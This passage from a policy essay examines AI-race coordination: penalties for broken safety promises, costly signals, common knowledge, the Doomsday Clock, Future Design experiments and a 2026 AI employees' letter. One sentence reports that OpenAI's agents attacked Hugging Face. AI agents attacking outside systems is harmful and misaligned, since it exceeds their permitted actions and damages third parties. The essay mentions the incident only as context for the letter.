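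Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks reducing the risks requires strong liability, regulation and a change in the competition that drives unsafe decisions. Even a perfectly enforced accord would not change that competition, because each company would monitor its models but remain just as afraid that a rival would release first.

Rost's stricter test of accountability requires that outsiders can see what a company does, that a competent body can compel it to explain itself, and that the same body can impose consequences. In his assessment, which is one person's judgment, American regulation of AI medical devices does well on all three, because the Food and Drug Administration reviews devices before sale and can order recalls. Under the accord, auditors see part of what a company does and a board committee can ask for explanations, but only the company can impose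 consequences.

Existing agencies may therefore be able to punish a developer that lies about having an auditor or a monitoring system. They are much less likely to make a developer delay a model, because no company promised in the accord to delay anything.

### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

A company that expects a penalty for breaking promises has a reason to make fewer of them. Suppose a developer thinks it has an 80 percent chance of finishing safeguards by June, and that promising to do so would bring it goodwill worth 10. If the penalty for breaking the promise is 20, the expected penalty is 4, so the developer makes the promise. If the penalty is 60, the expected penalty is 12, so it makes no promise. A rival that is 95 percent sure of finishing still promises when the penalty is 60, because its expected penalty is only 3.

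In this example, the higher penalty removes the less reliable promise, which makes the remaining one more informative. Customers might then value it more. If goodwill rose from 10 to 15, the first developer would promise again too. But that developer may have been unsure it could keep its promise only because the safeguards were difficult to build, and difficult safeguards are often the most worth attempting.

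Evidence of this effect comes from listed companies. American executives used to complain that they avoided publishing forecasts because shareholders would sue if the forecasts proved wrong. In 1995 Congress gave companies some protection from such suits if they labelled a forecast as uncertain and explained the main risks. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that technology companies published more forecasts of sales and earnings afterwards. Other things changed in the late 1990s too, but the result suggests that legal risk discourages companies from making statements that could turn out to be wrong.

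Anthropic weakened its policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing suggests that the law may have prompted the change, but the company gave other reasons, and a fine of at most $1 million per violation seems too small to explain it.

Legislators can reduce the problem by deciding part of what companies must promise. California's SB 53 already requires every large developer's framework to cover certain subjects, but the company can still choose undemanding safeguards. A stronger law could set minimum safeguards and treat anything a company promises beyond them as a goal. A company that missed a goal would have to explain why publicly, while one that lied about it would face a large fine. SB 53, by contrast, sets the same maximum penalty for failing to follow an ambitious framework as for misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

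## Symbols, public statements and long-lasting signals

An open letter, a ceremony or a monument can change decisions without legally binding anyone, if it changes what people believe about each other. In Game B, for example, anything that raised both developers' confidence in each other above two thirds would make them wait.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can enforce it. Listeners can believe cheap talk when the speaker has no reason to lie. If two drivers meet on a narrow road and one waves to show that she will pull over, the other believes her, because neither wants a crash. Developers in Game B have little reason to believe a promise to wait, because even a developer that planned to rush would make one.

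The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 what makes a signal believable. In his model, employers can't see which applicants are productive. Suppose they pay 2 to people with a degree and 1 to people without one, and the effort of getting a degree is equivalent to losing 0.5 in pay for a productive person and 1.5 for an unproductive person. Only productive people will get degrees, so employers can treat a degree as a sign of productivity, even if the courses teach nothing useful. If the effort were equivalent to 0.5 for everyone, everyone would get a degree and employers would learn nothing from it. A costly signal therefore has to be harder to send, relative to its benefits, for people who lack the quality it is meant to show.

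By this standard, admitting outside evaluators is a fairly good signal. Any developer that does so loses some staff time and risks its trade secrets, but a careless one also risks having its failures published. A delay is harder to interpret because careful and careless developers lose the same sales, although the careful one at least gets safety work that it values. The size of the sacrifice in Anthropic's six-week delay is also unclear, since the company's share price rose that day.

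In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon described two ways for a government to show that it is serious in a crisis. It can sink costs, which means taking a loss now regardless of what it does later, or tie its hands, which means arranging to suffer one later if it backs down. Mobilizing troops does some of both, because the money is gone immediately and the army is better placed to fight. A public threat mostly ties a leader's hands, because voters may punish her for not carrying it out, a punishment political scientists call an audience cost. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands also makes war more likely because it is harder to retreat.

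A signal is a commitment device only if it ties the sender's hands, making it less attractive to back out later. A sunk cost may reveal what the sender intends, but it doesn't change how attractive their later choices are.

### Everyone knows that everyone knows

Information is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Michael Chwe's book *Rational Ritual* (2001) argues that public ceremonies are useful largely because they create common knowledge.

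Suppose X and Y each privately receive the same alarming test result, which makes each willing to wait if it expects the other to wait. X doesn't know that Y has seen the result, so X may rush. Even if X finds out that Y has seen it, X may worry that Y doesn't know X has found out, and that Y will rush as a precaution. If an auditor reads the result aloud to both chief executives in the same room, these doubts disappear.

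One of Chwe's examples is advertising during the Super Bowl, the most watched event on American television. Apple introduced the Macintosh during the 1984 game. A computer was more useful if other people bought the same kind, and viewers knew that millions of others were seeing the same advertisement. Chwe found that companies selling such products tended to advertise on popular programs and pay more per viewer. This fits his theory, though such companies might have other reasons to want large audiences.

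Common knowledge helps only people who would act together if each were sure the others would too. In Game A, each developer would still do better by rushing even if both heard the test result together. In Game B, a public report that one developer is already rushing would make the other rush too.

### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock shows how close the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* thinks humanity is to destroying itself. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew it for the magazine's cover in 1947, with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. According to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, she chose that position because "it suited my eye".

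Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, decided alone when to move the hands of the Doomsday Clock until he died in 1973. A group of experts, now called the Science and Security Board, has done so since. It meets in June and November to discuss world events and announces the time in January (CNN, 2018). No formula determines the time. The hands did not move during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. In *Does the Doomsday Clock actually mean anything?* (Kelvey, 2023), the historian Alex Wellerstein explains that Rabinowitch alone was in charge and the crisis ended before he had a chance to change the time.

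On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The announcement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), mainly blames the great powers for becoming more aggressive and nationalistic. It also criticizes the Trump administration for revoking an earlier order on AI safety, and warns that AI could help people design new pathogens.

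An annual ceremony that newspapers worldwide cover is a good way to create common knowledge. Alexandra Bell, who runs the *Bulletin*, doubts that a plain statement by scientists would reach as many people. She told 404 Media that more people are paying attention to the Doomsday Clock than ever before (*The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?*, 2026).

There is good evidence only that the Doomsday Clock attracts attention. Wellerstein points out that people write articles about the Clock but that it has never produced a public outcry or radical change. The hands have often moved back after a treaty, as they did after the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963 and the START treaty in 1991, so those changes were responses to government decisions, not causes of them. The *Bulletin*'s own history credits the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to its two signatories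 and to public opposition in Western Europe. Discover's *The Doomsday Clock’s Advance Toward Destruction Mirrors a Decline in Our Well-Being* describes a study that found a correlation between the Clock's settings and people's health, but this doesn't show that the Clock affected anyone's decisions. No study seems to have linked a setting to a later government decision.

The Clock may also be losing what influence it has. The board has not moved the hands back since 2010, and a forward move is less informative if such moves are also common in ordinary years. Suppose one year in five is exceptionally dangerous, and the board moves the hands forward in 90 percent of those years. If it also moves them forward in 10 percent of ordinary years, a forward move raises the probability that the year is exceptional from 20 to 69 percent. If it does so in 60 percent of ordinary years, the probability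 rises only to 27 percent. Joseph Cirincione, a nuclear policy expert who supports the Clock, worries that it loses its power so close to midnight. DT Next's *Mobilising fear* says that it has outlived its usefulness.

Simon Beard, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, defends setting the Doomsday Clock so close to midnight. He sees the Clock as a measure of how far leaders' cooperation falls short of what the risks require, and that shortfall could last for decades. The Clock may be accurate, but a reading that barely changes from year to year gives busy officials little reason to act differently.

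### A clock for ten thousand years

The inventor Danny Hillis has been working since 1989 on a clock meant to run for 10,000 years. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, is paying for a full-size version inside a mountain in West Texas. It is entirely mechanical and hundreds of feet tall. It keeps time using energy from temperature differences between day and night, and sunlight corrects it around the summer solstice. According to the Environment & Society Portal's *Clock of the Long Now*, the builders use durable materials such as titanium and want future caretakers to be able to maintain it with Bronze Age tools.

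The clock doesn't use energy to display the time when nobody is there. Visitors see the date and time of the last visit, and have to wind the mechanism to bring the display up to date. Hillis hopes this will give them a sense of continuity with the people before and after them.

The clock's makers want people to think further ahead. Bezos writes on the project's website, *10,000 Year Clock*, that humans can now create "civilization-scale problems" and will probably need more long-term thinking. Hillis says in *Danny Hillis answers frequently asked questions about the 10,000-year clock* that monuments such as the pyramids connect us with the past, but we have nothing similar for the future.

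When asked in 2024 what difference the clock had made, Hillis mentioned references to it in children's books and people who told him it had made them think seriously about the next 10,000 years. These are anecdotes from someone who has spent decades on the project, and none involves a decision that the clock changed. However, the clock wasn't running yet, and an effect on how children think could take a generation to appear.

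The clock is a signal with a large sunk cost, but most of that cost fell on one very rich man, Jeff Bezos. Press reports have put his contribution at $42 million. For someone with $200 billion, that is like $21 for someone with $100,000. The spending is also weak evidence of how he will run his companies, because building the clock doesn't make short-sighted business decisions any less profitable.

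The Texas clock is also a poor way to create common knowledge. Hillis chose a remote site because things tend to survive longer where few people go, so visitors will have to hike through rough desert. He says most of the clock's value lies in its story, which people can hear anywhere. But they hear it at different times and have no particular reason to think others are paying attention, whereas the Doomsday Clock makes the news every January.

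### Speaking for people who don't exist yet

People have to draw their own conclusions about the future from a monument. Researchers in Japan have tried the more direct approach of having someone in the room speak for future generations.

*Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea in a laboratory game. Each group of three people stood for one generation and chose between two sums of money. Taking the larger sum reduced both options for the next group, while taking the smaller one left them unchanged. For example, if a group choosing between $36 and $27 took the $36, the next group would have to choose between $27 and $18. Each group had ten minutes to discuss the choice, according to *The impact of imaginary future generations*, and then divided the money among its members.

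Only 28 percent of ordinary three-person groups chose option B, compared with 60 percent of groups in which the researchers asked one member to negotiate on behalf of future generations. That member could argue but had no veto.

The result did not carry over to Dhaka, Bangladesh. Saijo (2025) reports in *Future design* that about 30 percent of groups there chose option B whether or not somebody played the future person. The researchers then changed the procedure so that all three participants first imagined themselves as the next generation and chose what they would want the current one to do. They then chose again in their own role, and a majority vote settled any disagreement. With this procedure, more than 80 percent chose option B.

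In an experiment in Nepal, 85 percent of people chose the sustainable option when they knew that the researchers would publish their reasons for the choice and keep them for later generations, compared with 64 percent otherwise. Karnofsky describes a similar effect at Anthropic, where the prospect of having to explain a change in public discouraged staff from weakening safeguards.

Saijo helped invent the method, which he calls Future Design, so his review is not neutral. The experiments still provide better evidence than exists for either clock, because they compare what people did with and without the device. But the stakes were small, and no generation faced a competitor. The results are therefore relevant to a developer's temptation to abandon its own plan, but hardly at all to its fear of rivals. Several Japanese towns and companies have used the method since the town of Yahaba adopted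 it in 2015. Its effect there is harder to determine, because nobody can observe what a town would have decided without it.

#### The Welsh commissioner

Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 requires ministers, councils and other public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. It also created a permanent post, the Future Generations Commissioner, to speak for future people. Ministers appoint each commissioner for seven years.

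The commissioner can advise public bodies, review how they work and make recommendations, but can't fine anyone or block a decision. A body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way of meeting the same aim, and it must publish its response. This is an escape clause that requires a public explanation, much like California's rule on changes to safety frameworks.

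The best-known case is a planned motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed it, but a planning inspector recommended building it. In 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road because of its cost and the environmental damage it would cause. Howe's objections may have made that decision easier to defend, but the cost alone could explain it.

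Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act has proved hard to enforce. In 2019, a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use it to challenge a school closure because she considered its duties too general and aspirational. In 2025, the Auditor General for Wales found that the Act had influenced some public bodies but was not bringing about the system-wide change it was meant to produce. No one has compared decisions in Wales with similar ones elsewhere carefully enough to say how much the Future Generations Commissioner changed.

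### "Pacing the Frontier"

The clearest recent example of a public statement in AI is "Pacing the Frontier", an employees' letter published on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said soon afterwards that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

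The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, and there were no tools for coordinating a slowdown. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

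In their letter, the employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they named no tools, limits or deadlines. Some news reports missed this. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the staff wanted the government to slow AI development. A public statement creates common knowledge only of what people think it said, so some officials may have rejected a request the employees had not made.

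#### Who signed

The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz notes that xAI was conspicuously missing and reproduces an early count comparing signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

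| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8 percent |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3 percent |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9 percent |

Senior researchers were more likely to sign than these shares suggest, and many of the other employees work in sales or administration.

In Spence's terms, signing was a weak signal for many of these people. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so their employees risked little by signing it. A signature from someone whose employer opposed the letter would be stronger evidence of how worried that person was. The companies also risked little, because they were supporting tools that others would have to build and that might never restrain them.

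#### What they disagreed about

The signatories expressed different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government gets involved.

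The letter therefore made it common knowledge that many people who build frontier AI are worried about its speed. Before that, an anxious researcher might have thought she was unusual. But the letter did not show how many of them would support any particular limit, which a government would need to know before imposing one.

### How a leading country could reassure others

The letter called for an international effort, which other governments would be more willing to join if they trusted the country leading in AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could earn that trust. It considers a case in which American AI becomes powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. A rival that expected this might start a war to prevent it, so the United States would be safer if it could show that it would not use its AI to threaten them.

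Patell and Guest see two main obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that has since become far more powerful. The second, the type shift problem, is that the people in charge, or their aims, may change. Strotz's family of brothers had a similar difficulty.

They compare four kinds of costly signal:

| Kind of cost | When the country pays | Example |
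|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | A promise that voters and allies would remember |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Assets held in escrow by a third party |

Sunk costs are a poor signal of restraint here. Suppose avoiding a war is worth 10 to any country, and an aggressive country would gain another 20 by using its AI to dominate others. A restrained country would pay up to 10 to reassure its rivals, but an aggressive one would pay up to 30, because it needs peace until it is ready to dominate them. The aggressive country will therefore match any payment the restrained one is willing to make. Installment costs have the same flaw. Tying hands could work in principle, but the penalty for breaking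 the promise would have to exceed 20.

Patell and Guest doubt that audience costs could be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it, and other countries might by then be too weak to punish the United States. They find escrow more promising because it doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval. But the assets would have to be worth more than domination, and no government has much experience with escrow of this kind.

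A stronger option is a foreclosure guarantee, which makes the feared action impossible. For example, a country could build only AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries' sovereignty. But nobody knows how to make models refuse reliably, and rivals would also have to be sure there were no secret models. Even a model that always refused such requests might help invent other weapons or build a successor that did not refuse.

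The paper argues that signals are more likely to work when rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival would start a war only if it thought the chance of an American attack that threatened its survival was above 30 percent. If it currently puts that chance at 40 percent, several weak signals, such as regular diplomacy and a written instruction to American models to respect sovereignty, would be enough if together they lowered it to 25 percent. This reasoning seems right, but nobody can observe the rival's estimate, and the paper offers no evidence that such signals have changed one.

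A leading AI developer that wants to reassure its competitors faces the same two problems on a smaller scale. A deposit of $400 million might restrain it this year but be a minor expense after its next breakthrough.

### Whether symbols lead to rules or replace them

Some people support symbolic acts because binding rules may follow. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on ozone research but accepted no limits on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol, which grew out of the convention, set limits two years later. Mowshowitz hopes for something similar from the employees' letter, since nobody will be able to negotiate an AI slowdown during an emergency. A reader of his post who sometimes talks to policymakers added that public statements by credible people give officials political cover to act.

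The ozone case is encouraging, but many declarations have led nowhere, and people remember the successes. Governments also had new scientific evidence of an ozone hole by 1987. In *A Timely Prophet?*, Vuori (2010) studies the Doomsday Clock as a way of presenting dangers as security matters. He concludes that images can help or hinder such efforts, but finds it hard to see how images alone could succeed without existing institutions.

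Others fear that symbols make binding rules less likely by giving the impression that someone is dealing with the problem. Climate policy research provides some experimental evidence for this. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) found that people were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a mild measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the mild measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

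Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, made a related criticism of the letter. He was glad it existed, but objected that phrases such as "strengthen oversight" make the danger sound manageable by ordinary means. Mowshowitz replied that stronger wording would have lost many signatures. Both are probably right, and the experiments on carbon taxes suggest that signatories can partly solve the problem by saying plainly how little a statement will achieve by itself. The letter does this reasonably well by saying that the tools for slowing down don't exist.

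It is too early to tell which view fits the letter better. In September Amodei used the letter's title in his call for an industry-wide slowdown, and the White House accord followed within weeks. But the attack on Hugging Face could explain both, and the accord doesn't limit anyone's pace. A better test is whether the US government pays for research into ways of checking other countries' training runs. The hotline between the United States and China doesn't count, because it doesn't let either country inspect the other.

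Another reader of Mowshowitz's post thinks employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, and cites the 2023 letter that brought Altman back to OpenAI. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed that letter, whereas the 2026 signatories made up about 4 percent of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and did not threaten to leave. They could have promised to stop working on automated AI research if no tools for pacing it existed by a certain date. That promise would have bound them, but people like Sawyer would probably not have signed it.
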